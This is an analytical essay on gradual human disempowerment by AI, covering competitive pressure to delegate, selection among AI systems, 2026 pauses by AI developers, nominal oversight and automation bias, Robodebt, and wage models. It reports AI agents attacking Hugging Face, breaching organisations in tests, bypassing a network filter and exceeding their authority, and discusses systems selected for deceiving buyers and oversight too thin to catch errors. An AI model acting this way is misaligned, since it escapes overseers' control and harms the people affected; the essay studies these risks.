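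In the story, technology companies start selling software that reads a business's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can also direct their staff, and it gradually replaces managers at every level, including some chief executives. Another version writes programs, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots can do almost any job more cheaply than people. Life gets better in nearly every country, and many of those who lose their jobs get enough money to retire.

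Companies that insist on human workers can't match the prices of fully automated ones, so almost all of them either automate or close. Automated companies in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing then begin to supply one another. Together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside it but still sells many cheap products to the rest of the world.

Auditors can't follow what the companies are doing because there are no records a person could read. Board members can't tell whether the companies serve humanity or merely keep it content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies for their basic needs and can't stop them. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen. At best, people shut the companies down and then live through decades of hardship and perhaps famine. At worst, they fight the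 companies or die out before they can organise.

The most useful part of the story is a second competitive pressure, which comes from business partners. A company gains speed by automating its own work, but it can gain more by preferring to deal with other automated companies, which answer at once. A business that waits for a person to approve each contract then becomes an unattractive partner as well as an expensive supplier. In this account, fast companies would seek each other out, whereas Scott Alexander expected loops that exclude people to form only by accident.

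This doesn't fully answer Alexander, because somebody still has to want what the companies make. In the story, the companies pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status that their software learned by imitating human business leaders, so they keep growing when growth no longer helps any human. The software is not aligned with its owners' interests. Competition alone can explain why people hand over control in the first half of the story, but the disaster in the second half also requires software that pursues goals its owners would reject if they understood them.

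Critch and Russell present this as fiction and give no probability. To make it more plausible, they point out that people built oil and tobacco companies and have found them very hard to regulate. They also note that some ants that feed on acacia trees have lost the ability to digest anything else and now spend their lives protecting the trees. The ants illustrate dependence well. The oil industry is a less convincing example, because it survives partly through lobbying but also because people keep buying oil.

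### Natural selection among AI systems and states

Companies compete by choosing which AI systems to use, so competition also affects which systems become common. Hendrycks argues that this amounts to natural selection, which requires only that the members of a population differ, that later members resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread faster than others. He thinks AI systems will easily meet all three conditions, because different users will want different systems, developers build new systems from old ones, and buyers will prefer the ones that work best.

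He uses the Price equation, a general description of how a trait spreads, to show that nothing here depends on biology. In its simplest form, when each generation copies the last exactly, the change in the average level of a trait is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where z is the trait, w is how fast its carriers multiply, and w̄ is the average of w. The market calculation above is a special case. If delegating companies multiply by 1.05 each quarter and the others by 1, delegation gains only about 0.05 percentage points of the market in the first quarter, but about 1.2 points in a quarter that begins with the market evenly divided. The covariance is small while nearly everybody behaves in the same way, which is why the early spread is so slow.

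Hendrycks expects selection to favour "selfish" systems, meaning those that spread at the expense of others, with or without intent. In his story, some companies tell their AI not to break the law, and less scrupulous companies tell theirs not to get caught. Those systems have more options, so they tend to earn more and other companies copy them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies the word even to a system that puts many people out of work with no concept of what a human is. Ordinary labour-saving machines would also meet that standard, so the label is a poor guide to danger. The *Overview* also relies heavily on Hendrycks's paper for this argument, so it shouldn't count as independent support.

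Hendrycks's three conditions can establish that selection happens, but not what it favours. Farmers have selected cattle for thousands of years, and cattle are now much easier to manage than their wild ancestors. Buyers might similarly select AI systems for honesty and obedience, but only as long as they can tell an honest system from one that is good at appearing honest, and Hendrycks thinks the most successful systems will deceive people. His argument is therefore stronger for traits that buyers can't see, or that hurt only other people, than for traits that hurt the buyer.

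A similar argument about societies, technological determinism, is much older than modern AI. It holds that technology shapes society more than people's choices do, and most historians and sociologists of technology have been wary of it. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe defended a moderate version, military–economic adaptationism, in which economic and military competition limit which technologies and forms of organisation societies can keep. He also argued that determinists and their critics could both be right, at different scales. A town or a company can often decide what to do with a technology. Over a long period and across many competing societies, such decisions may matter much less, because societies that made uncompetitive choices have lost wars or fallen behind.

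In *Anarchy as Architect* (International Studies Quarterly, 2024), Morgan MacInnes and colleagues argue that competitive pressure shapes how states are organised internally. "Anarchy" here means that no authority above states can protect them from each other. A state may dislike an effective way of organising its army or economy, but it can't safely refuse it once its rivals have adopted it. If governments that leave decisions to AI turned out to be more effective, other governments would face the same pressure to follow.

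Inefficient states can survive competition, so the word "mandatory" is too strong if it means that they all disappear. Monarchies, republics, large federations and tiny principalities have coexisted for centuries, some protected by stronger neighbours. Competition removes only the practices that weaken a state enough to endanger it. Whether human control of government would weaken a state that much is an open question, and the answer might differ between an army that must respond to missiles within seconds and a ministry that runs schools.

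### What AI developers did in 2026

The companies that build the most advanced AI are a good test of these ideas because they compete intensely and talk openly about it. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models require. An earlier version had committed the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. Transformer also covered the change in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). This is very close to what the argument predicts, since a company that considered a precaution worthwhile made it conditional on whether rivals could take advantage.

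In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then put a two-week pause on the training that prepares its newest models for release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it also kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's models breached three organisations during badly configured tests. The company announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

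OpenAI went further in September. After an agent got around a network filter during training, the company said it would pause all other training and testing that let its most capable models use tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI also dropped its plan to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October because the model didn't reliably stay within its authority in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Two days later, Google announced a new leading model.

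These pauses are good evidence against the strongest version of the argument, in which competition makes it impossible for a leading company to stop, but they fit a weaker version quite well. The pauses came after incidents that had embarrassed the companies, so the expected loss from carrying on had risen for the companies themselves and not only for society. In terms of the earlier example, the company's own loss from a failure turned out to be well above 200. The summer pauses also lasted only weeks, and OpenAI began releasing its previous model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, less than a week after restarting its largest training run. By early October it was too soon to know whether OpenAI would lose customers because of the September pause.

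On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that countries cooperate globally. Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, the one proposal it could carry out alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the general aim and promised to match that commitment, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). A few days later Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, though according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) his own company had postponed a model.

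Executives have reasons to exaggerate the pressure they face. "Our competitors would do it anyway" is a convenient excuse, and a company that is ahead would benefit if everybody else slowed down. Still, in February Amodei's company made its own restraint depend on its lead, and in September he asked the whole industry to slow down together. One would expect both actions from somebody who thinks he can't slow down very far alone.

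### Few rivals who meet repeatedly

Altman's promise to match Anthropic suggests that developers might escape the pressure if each agreed to hold back on the condition that the others did too. In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Tom Davidson asks how strong the selection for ruthless competition is compared with leaders' interest in keeping control. He counts two dominant countries, the United States and China, and a few leading AI companies, all run by perhaps dozens of people in total. He finds it hard to see how those people would compete so fiercely that they all lost their power, especially if they had honest AI advisers to warn them.

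He thinks their situation is probably a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other once but both do better if they keep cooperating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers choose each year whether to show restraint or to race. If both show restraint, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single year, racing is better whatever the other does. But if racing would lead the rival to race in every later year, a developer that races gains 2 in the first year and loses 2 in each year after that. Restraint is then worthwhile as long as each developer values next year's result at least half as much as this year's.

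The threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation only if each developer can see what the other is doing and will have a chance to respond the next year. If one year of racing could give a developer a permanent lead, its rival would never get that chance, and the game would in effect be played only once. Many people who work on AI believe that a short lead could become permanent, particularly if AI systems start to improve themselves, and that belief could make cooperation fail even if it is wrong.

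Historical evidence gives Davidson some support. *Technological Change and the International System* found that over the past two hundred years, states adopted technology faster when power was spread among more of them. Changes in the concentration of power came before changes in the speed of adoption, and governments promoted new technology partly because they worried about growing competition from abroad. Two dominant powers might therefore each face less pressure than ten would. But this evidence is about how fast states adopt technology, not whether they can refuse it, and building railways didn't require governments to hand over their decisions.

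Davidson also makes the best case he can against his own position. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies, separate AI industries in the United States, China, Europe and the Middle East, and hundreds of smaller companies that adapt the systems for particular customers. In this scenario, people who worry about losing control tend to start fewer AI companies and use less AI, so their share of the economy shrinks. Others join in and then change their beliefs to justify what they are doing. Society gradually comes to think that the future doesn't matter much, or that AI systems deserve to pursue their own goals. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but he still thinks it is far less likely than a few people seizing control or AI systems seeking power for themselves.

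AI developers also have fewer rivals than the businesses that use AI. The handful of developers can contact each other directly, whereas the furniture maker has thousands of competitors, most of whom she will never meet, and she can't check whether they still review what their software buys. Selection could therefore be weak among the leaders of AI companies and strong among ordinary businesses, in which case most people would lose influence and a few would keep it. Davidson thinks competition can push the furniture maker to let AI systems earn money for her without any supervision, but he sees no reason why it would push her to let them own the company.

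## How human oversight becomes nominal

Competition can push a company to stop reviewing AI decisions. Many organisations will keep their reviews because a law requires them or because customers like to hear that a person signed off, but oversight can fail there too. Oversight is effective when a human reviewer can detect a bad decision and change it. It is nominal when someone still opens the file and clicks "approve" but lacks that ability, so a bad decision would go through anyway.

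Whether oversight is real or nominal depends on how many of the bad decisions a reviewer stops. A high approval rate doesn't show this, because if an AI system is right 99% of the time, a good reviewer will also approve 99% of its decisions.

### What a reviewer needs

Suppose an AI system decides who gets council housing and an officer must confirm each refusal. To do this effectively, she needs information, time, competence, authority and a usable alternative.

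If her screen shows only the system's summary, she can't see the medical letter that the summary left out. But showing her more information may not help. In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) explain why present AI systems wear down the people supervising them. They point out that an agent produces a long, fast stream of plans, reasoning and actions. Even a simple question, such as why the agent changed its plan, can be impossible to answer in practice.

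The officer also has to know the housing rules well enough to recognise a wrong refusal, which is difficult if she has never assessed an application herself. Even if she spots a mistake, she may need two managers' signatures to overturn the refusal but only one click to confirm it. And if the council has dismissed everyone who used to assess applications, she can object to the system, but nobody is left to decide the cases without it. Mitchell similarly told CBS News that once people have lost the skills to fix a fault, they depend on the systems to fix themselves.

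Losing any one of the five can make her review nominal. Mitchell and colleagues note that governance frameworks specify what overseers should be able to do but contain little about whether a person could realistically do it at every decision.

### The arithmetic of review

A reviewer who works 480 minutes a day can spend eight minutes on each of 60 decisions. If AI raises the number to 600, she can either spend 48 seconds on each or spend eight minutes on each decision in a 10% sample. The organisation could hire nine more reviewers, but that might use up much of the money it saved by using AI.

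Suppose that 6 of the 600 decisions are bad and that she always recognises a bad one in eight minutes. If she reviews a random sample of 60, she finds 0.6 bad decisions a day on average, and none on about 53% of days. She will catch more by skimming all 600 if she can recognise more than a tenth of the bad ones in 48 seconds. But spending eight minutes on each sampled decision may give her enough time to work out why the system went wrong and how often it does so.

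Sampling can therefore restore control over a system even though most individual decisions go unchecked. For this to work, the failures must be common enough to turn up, similar enough that one leads her to the others, and reversible enough that finding them late still helps. Somebody must also be willing to stop the system. If a proportion p of decisions are bad, the chance that n random checks find at least one is

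1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) apply this calculation to audits of whether researchers understand work that AI did for them. If 25% of projects would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding a failure. If 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits. By the same formula, a failure rate of 0.1% requires about 4,600 checks, or 77 days of our reviewer's time. Such checks may be acceptable for mistakes the council can correct later, but they are nearly useless against a single payment that would empty its account.

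AI-assisted review can catch more bad decisions. Suppose a second AI system selects the 60 most doubtful decisions, and these include five of the six bad ones. The reviewer now catches five a day instead of 0.6. But she knows nothing about the other 540 except that the second system didn't select them. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such decisions are bad, she would have to check about 300 of them and find nothing wrong, which would take five full days. Doing this from time to time would give her good reason to trust the second system. Without such checks, she is just trusting the second system instead of the first, and both may miss the same kinds of errors.

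The kind of help the AI gives also matters. If it points to the rule that a refusal breaks, the officer can look up the rule and judge for herself in a minute. If it only returns a rating of "low risk", she has to believe the rating or assess the case from the beginning.

### What has happened inside companies

For *Humans in the Loop*, Armstrong and Shah (2026) of MIT studied how more than 20 companies, mainly in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing, experimented with generative AI. They interviewed technical leaders, managers and workers, and found that people were moving from doing tasks to supervising them. Some customer service staff now monitor a bot's conversations instead of talking to customers themselves. Some of the new supervisory work was tedious and some required considerable expertise, and the study found no consistent effect on the skills employers needed. Employers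 had a lot of choice in how they used AI, which suggests that the technology doesn't lead to one fixed result. But these were early experiments, and interviews can't show how many errors the new supervisors catch.

At software companies, programmers propose each change to a program as a "pull request", which colleagues normally review before anyone merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of 802 developers at one mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026 the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

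The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company automated most of the extra reviewing.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| An automated system reviewed it | About 19% | About 84% |
| A human reviewer wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
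| People approved it without comment | About 50% | About 50% |

These shares and the growth in volume suggest that human reviewers commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before. But the number that no human reviewer looked at grew roughly ninefold.

Quality did not visibly collapse. Developers later reversed a slightly smaller share of changes, and He and colleagues describe the share of pull requests merged as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85% according to a footnote. Perhaps much of the old human review was unnecessary. But the merge rate is a weak sign of quality once the standard for merging has become more lenient, and counting reversals misses outages, security holes and code that will be hard to maintain. The company also adopted AI unusually eagerly and set no limit on its AI spending, so other companies may see smaller changes.

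*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for AI activity outpacing its human reviewers, and warns that this can happen unnoticed long before anything fails. One would expect steady quality figures during that period, but also if the automated reviewers were good.

Developers of public AI projects also seem to be examining code less closely. Bodkin and colleagues analysed projects from 224 organisations and found that by June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Yet people still formally reviewed about 80% of the changes with no detectable AI use, the same share as before. Fewer comments needn't mean less attention, and some AI-written code probably went undetected.

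Other evidence is mixed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five coding agents drew more comments on average than human ones. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people made with AI received no explicit review before developers closed them. These findings are all compatible because some changes attract long discussions while others get no reviewer, and a large change can receive many comments but few per line.

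Programmers also use AI to cope with the extra reviewing. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed used it to understand pull requests and 25% used it to decide which changes deserved their attention. The survey's correlations don't indicate that this solves the problem of having too much to review. Interviews suggested that developers may turn to AI review because they are already overloaded.

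AI developers have delegated much of their own work to AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "led" 26% of its research and development in August 2026, meaning that Claude did most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised, corrected and approved the work. The person could do all of this without understanding the work. OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam has said that he barely looks at raw code now. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These are anecdotes, but neither company publishes a measure of how well its staff understand what AI produces for them.

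### Agreeing with a system that is usually right

Even a reviewer with plenty of time may accept a wrong answer because a machine gave it, a tendency called automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from about 82% to about 46%, so expertise protected them only partly.

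*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI advice made participants significantly less accurate than they were without any advice. This is a serious problem for oversight, because reviewers are needed to catch the AI's mistakes. According to the paper, showing people the AI's reasons doesn't reliably help and occasionally makes them trust a wrong answer more.

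Experiments of this kind usually include many more wrong answers than a good system would give, so they exaggerate how often reviewers would be misled at work. But they may understate how readily reviewers would defer to the system, because someone who sees one mistake in ten thousand decisions gets almost no practice in disagreeing. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must repeatedly give an agent permission to continue stop paying attention to what they are permitting.

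### Deference in private conversations

People also hand over judgement when no employer asks them to. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

In one paper's definition, someone is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. This differs from losing influence over outcomes, since a person with accurate beliefs and authentic values may still be powerless, but the two can overlap. In one of the paper's examples, someone who wants to protect a forest but is short of time has an AI system draft her public comment on a plan to clear it. If the draft misstates her position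 and she submits it anyway, she has taken part in the decision without expressing what she wants.

Someone's values are seldom clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Claude models screened the conversations and rated them from "none" to "severe". Severe potential for distorted beliefs, such as an assistant confirming a delusion about persecution, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. Severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions was rarer, but each still appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

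The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%, but no distorted value judgements. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Those rates are low, and they come from one week of one product's use. They probably also understate the true rates, since users who regret following the advice may never say so. The classifier's ratings fell within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale that is a fairly loose test. Among conversations that users chose to rate, moderate or severe potential seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though a change in who submitted ratings could explain the increase.

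Users gave a thumbs-up to these conversations more often than to others, which is the most worrying result for oversight. Developers who train their models to earn such approval may unintentionally encourage deference. People who enjoy deferring are also unlikely to complain that they have lost control.

### Losing skills and not replacing them

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when the machine fails and they must take over.

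*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly tested whether doctors lose skill this way. In that 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies at four Polish centres in the three months before and after the centres introduced AI that helps detect growths. They counted only procedures that 19 experienced doctors performed without the AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season might explain some or all of the fall.

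AI can also help people learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported that doctors who trained with AI did better on quality measures in later colonoscopies, although the study included only six doctors. But in randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), which Bodkin and colleagues cite, programmers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar software library understood it less well and were worse at debugging than those who didn't. On average, they weren't significantly faster either.

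When training declines because people expect automation (anticipatory disinvestment), there may later be too few experts to check the AI. Suppose training a junior employee costs 100 and returns 20 for each year her skill is needed. If the employer expects to need the skill for 20 years, the training returns 400. If it expects AI to take over in four years, the training returns only 80, so the employer stops offering it. If that forecast is wrong, or if AI does the work but still needs checking, the employer will be short of experts. It may not notice for years because its existing experts haven't retired yet.

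Medicine came close to a real example. Armstrong and Shah recall that in 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton warned medical schools to stop training radiologists. Students who entered medical school that year would only now be qualifying as radiologists. If the schools had listened, hospitals would be missing a generation of the people best able to check what AI finds in a scan. The schools ignored him, so the episode shows how the mechanism could work but not that it is happening, which nobody has yet measured well.

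### Deliberation as a cost

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) extends the argument from individual reviewers to whole institutions. Policy myopia is the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect less visible long-term risks. Sahoo expects advanced AI to make it worse by promoting whatever attracts attention. Officials would then have to respond quickly, and human deliberation would start to look too slow next to a system that answers at once.

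Each time an institution bypasses deliberation, its staff get less practice and lose standing. Analysts who study distant risks keep getting pulled into emergencies, and eventually they leave. Rebuilding their departments would require money that the next crisis also needs. Sahoo calls this loss of expertise a "capacity cascade". By the end, people still vote and representatives still pass budgets, but they mostly ratify what AI systems recommend.

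The idea is somewhat persuasive because the cost of deliberation appears in a budget, while its main benefit, the mistakes it prevents, does not. Sahoo's numbers deserve much less weight because they follow from the assumptions of a simulation, and no data from a real institution support them. In the simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years if people have formal ways to contest decisions and neglected problems receive a guaranteed minimum of attention.

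Governments also face less competition than companies do. Courts, second chambers and public inquiries have survived long-standing complaints that they are slow, partly because opposition parties and litigants find them useful. Fewer people defend deliberation inside a department, and it is easier to bypass because officials can ignore a lawyer's memo more easily than a minister can abolish an appeal court.

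### Robodebt

Australian officials did something very similar in a scheme called Robodebt, which began in 2015 and was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The scheme spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what she had reported each fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the second half. The calculation would show her earning A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. Unless she could prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years earlier, the government could demand the money back.

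Staff used to investigate such discrepancies themselves. Automation removed most of that work, and the number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

Officials had information that should have stopped the scheme. Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way would not be lawful without new legislation. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled that the averages couldn't prove a debt. The tribunal could cancel the debts in the cases it heard, but it couldn't end the scheme, and its rulings attracted little attention because the department didn't appeal. The government did not concede in the Federal Court that one of these debts was unlawful until November 2019. The next year it promised to refund about A$720 million. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

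Robodebt used sums a clerk could have done by hand, not AI in the modern sense, and ministers and senior officials kept the scheme running. It is good evidence that a government can fail for years to correct an automated mistake even when it still has its lawyers and tribunals. It is little help in judging whether AI would make better or worse decisions than people, and an AI system able to read payslips might have avoided this error.

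The case also shows that people can recover control. Recipients had access to courts, journalists and elected representatives, and once they learned how the government had calculated their debts, the flaw was easy to explain. Correcting it still took about four years. If an AI system had decided each debt by a process that nobody could fully reconstruct, recipients would have found it much harder to prove that it was making the same mistake with everyone else.

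## The economy: wages, ownership and who directs spending

Most people influence the economy by working and by spending what they earn. In early 2025, Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at around 70% of US GDP (the value of everything the country produces in a year) and pay for human work at around 60%. The two figures overlap because one measures what people buy and the other what they earn. If millions of shoppers switch from butter to margarine, farmers will plant more oilseed without anyone having to vote for it.

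The labour share is the part of national income paid for human work. If it fell close to zero, most households would need income from property or from the state to keep any influence as customers.

### Why AI might differ from earlier machines

A power loom or a washing machine does one kind of work. People who lost that work could move to other jobs, which machines often made more productive and better paid. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the calculator, which does arithmetic but needs a person who knows which sum to do. AI systems can increasingly both choose the sum and do it, so a worker who loses her job to AI may find that AI can also do the job she hoped to move to.

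*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) argues that once AI can do all the elementary tasks that make up work, it can also do any new job, because a new job is just a new combination of those tasks. This responds to the usual claim that technology creates jobs nobody had imagined. The elementary tasks are much smaller than those in a job description. For example, writing prompts for AI systems was a new occupation, but it combined old tasks: deciding what you want, drafting a request, reading the answer and judging whether to try again.

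This is a good reason not to rely on the historical pattern, but it doesn't show that AI will ever be able to do every task. Korinek and Suh also suggest that society might keep some of the work of priests, judges and lawmakers for humans, even if machines could do it.

### How wages could rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh start their model with a list of tasks ordered by complexity, which they interpret as the computing power a machine needs to do each task. Adding up a spreadsheet takes very little computing power, while walking over uneven ground takes a lot, although people find it easy. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises over time. The economy needs all the tasks, and doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing another.

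Automation raises wages at first. Machines take over the simple tasks, workers concentrate on the rest, and each worker's contribution becomes more valuable because everything the machines produce still needs some human work to complete it. But as machines become able to do more tasks, the available machines must cover more of them, while workers crowd into the few that remain. Eventually an extra worker adds no more to output than an extra machine, so no employer will pay the worker more than the machine would cost.

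Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital (machines, in this case) and L the number of workers, measured so that one unit of either does the same amount of an automated task. Human work stays scarce only while

K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are ten units of capital and one worker. The condition then fails when machines can do about 91% of tasks. If the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another, is 0.5, and output starts at 1, the model gives

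output Y = 1 / [Φ²/10 + (1 − Φ)²] and wage w = [(1 − Φ)Y]².

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Wages peak when machines can do about 70% of tasks. At 90%, wages have fallen to a quarter of their peak, although the remaining 10% of tasks still require a person.

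The table keeps the amount of capital fixed. In practice people would save and build more machines, which would make workers scarce again, so Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and capital accumulation. They simulate four versions:

- If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2% a year and wages rise roughly in step.
- If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before that point. The economy ends up growing by 18% a year.
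- If machines can do everything within five years, the collapse comes after about three.
- If a burst of automation gives way to slow progress, wages collapse but start to recover around the ninth year, once there is enough capital.

The 20-year and five-year figures come from a guess that Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023. The simulations therefore show what would follow if automation were that fast, and are not evidence that it will be. More generally, wages in the model collapse if machines become able to do every task, however much people save, but can rise forever if enough tasks always remain for people.

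A falling labour share is therefore a poor warning sign by itself. In the table, it drops from 100% to 65% while wages more than quadruple. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) estimates that more automation would still raise wages in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries. It attributes 16% of the growth in US real wages between 1954 and 2019 to a falling labour share. That fall is hard to reconcile with Kulveit and colleagues' description of the US share as remarkably stable for over a century.

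Average wages can also hide large differences between workers. In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), people who compete with AI can't earn more than the AI costs, so their pay falls as AI improves. Pay grows faster than the economy for people who both help build AI and work alongside it, because other industries have to compete with AI companies to hire them. Pay for people whose work AI neither replaces nor requires roughly keeps pace with GDP.

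### Competition for things nobody can make more of

*Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2018) considers machines that are perfect substitutes for human workers. Adding one such machine lowers wages at first, and owners of capital gain as much in total as workers lose. If people can then build more of everything else that production requires, wages may recover completely. Workers would then be no poorer than before, although the human share of labour income would still fall towards zero as the machines multiply.

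Workers do become poorer if production needs something nobody can make more of, such as land. Suppose labour always receives 70% of income and landowners receive 30%. If machines multiply the supply of labour by ten, output rises about fivefold. The hourly wage halves, because five times as much income is spread over ten times as much labour. The rent on each field rises fivefold, so an hour's pay rents a tenth as much land as before.

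Even if production doesn't need much land, people need somewhere to live. Korinek and Stiglitz describe rich owners taking the homes near a city centre while workers move further out and spend longer travelling. Wages could buy as many manufactured goods as before while housing became unaffordable.

When Korinek and Suh added a scarce resource that receives 10% of income to their most reassuring simulation, the one with slow automation, wages peaked after about ten years and human work stopped being scarce after 25. They assumed that technology improved only through automation. If AI also sped up research, it could raise wages along with everything else, and it might find ways to use less of a scarce resource such as land or energy.

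### What has happened to jobs so far

The strongest evidence that AI is already reducing employment concerns people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest provider of payroll software in the United States. After adjusting for changes affecting whole companies, it found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed jobs, while employment of experienced workers was stable.

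*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, revised in August 2026 with data up to June, reports that young people's employment in exposed jobs was about 19% lower than it would have been if it had followed employment in less exposed jobs. The gap had been 15% in July 2025, according to a report by the Greek news site Newsit, *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. Employers had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing large numbers of existing staff.

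The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds* reports that young people's employment fell by about 11% in the most exposed 40% of jobs and grew by 10% in the other 60%. Nearly half of the gap between the two groups therefore comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. Across all ages, employment in the most and least exposed jobs hardly differed.

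The economists don't claim to have shown that AI caused the change. InfoCom's *Stanford* (2026) lists their reservations: the gap narrows when they account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI was widespread, and the gaps are larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. But the pattern persists when they exclude technology companies or account for interest rates and remote work, and the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked.

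Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same problem in a US government household survey and didn't find it. Unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026 was not unusually high for the summer, and it hadn't risen significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate hadn't risen significantly either. They did find some sign of higher unemployment in occupations that allow remote work.

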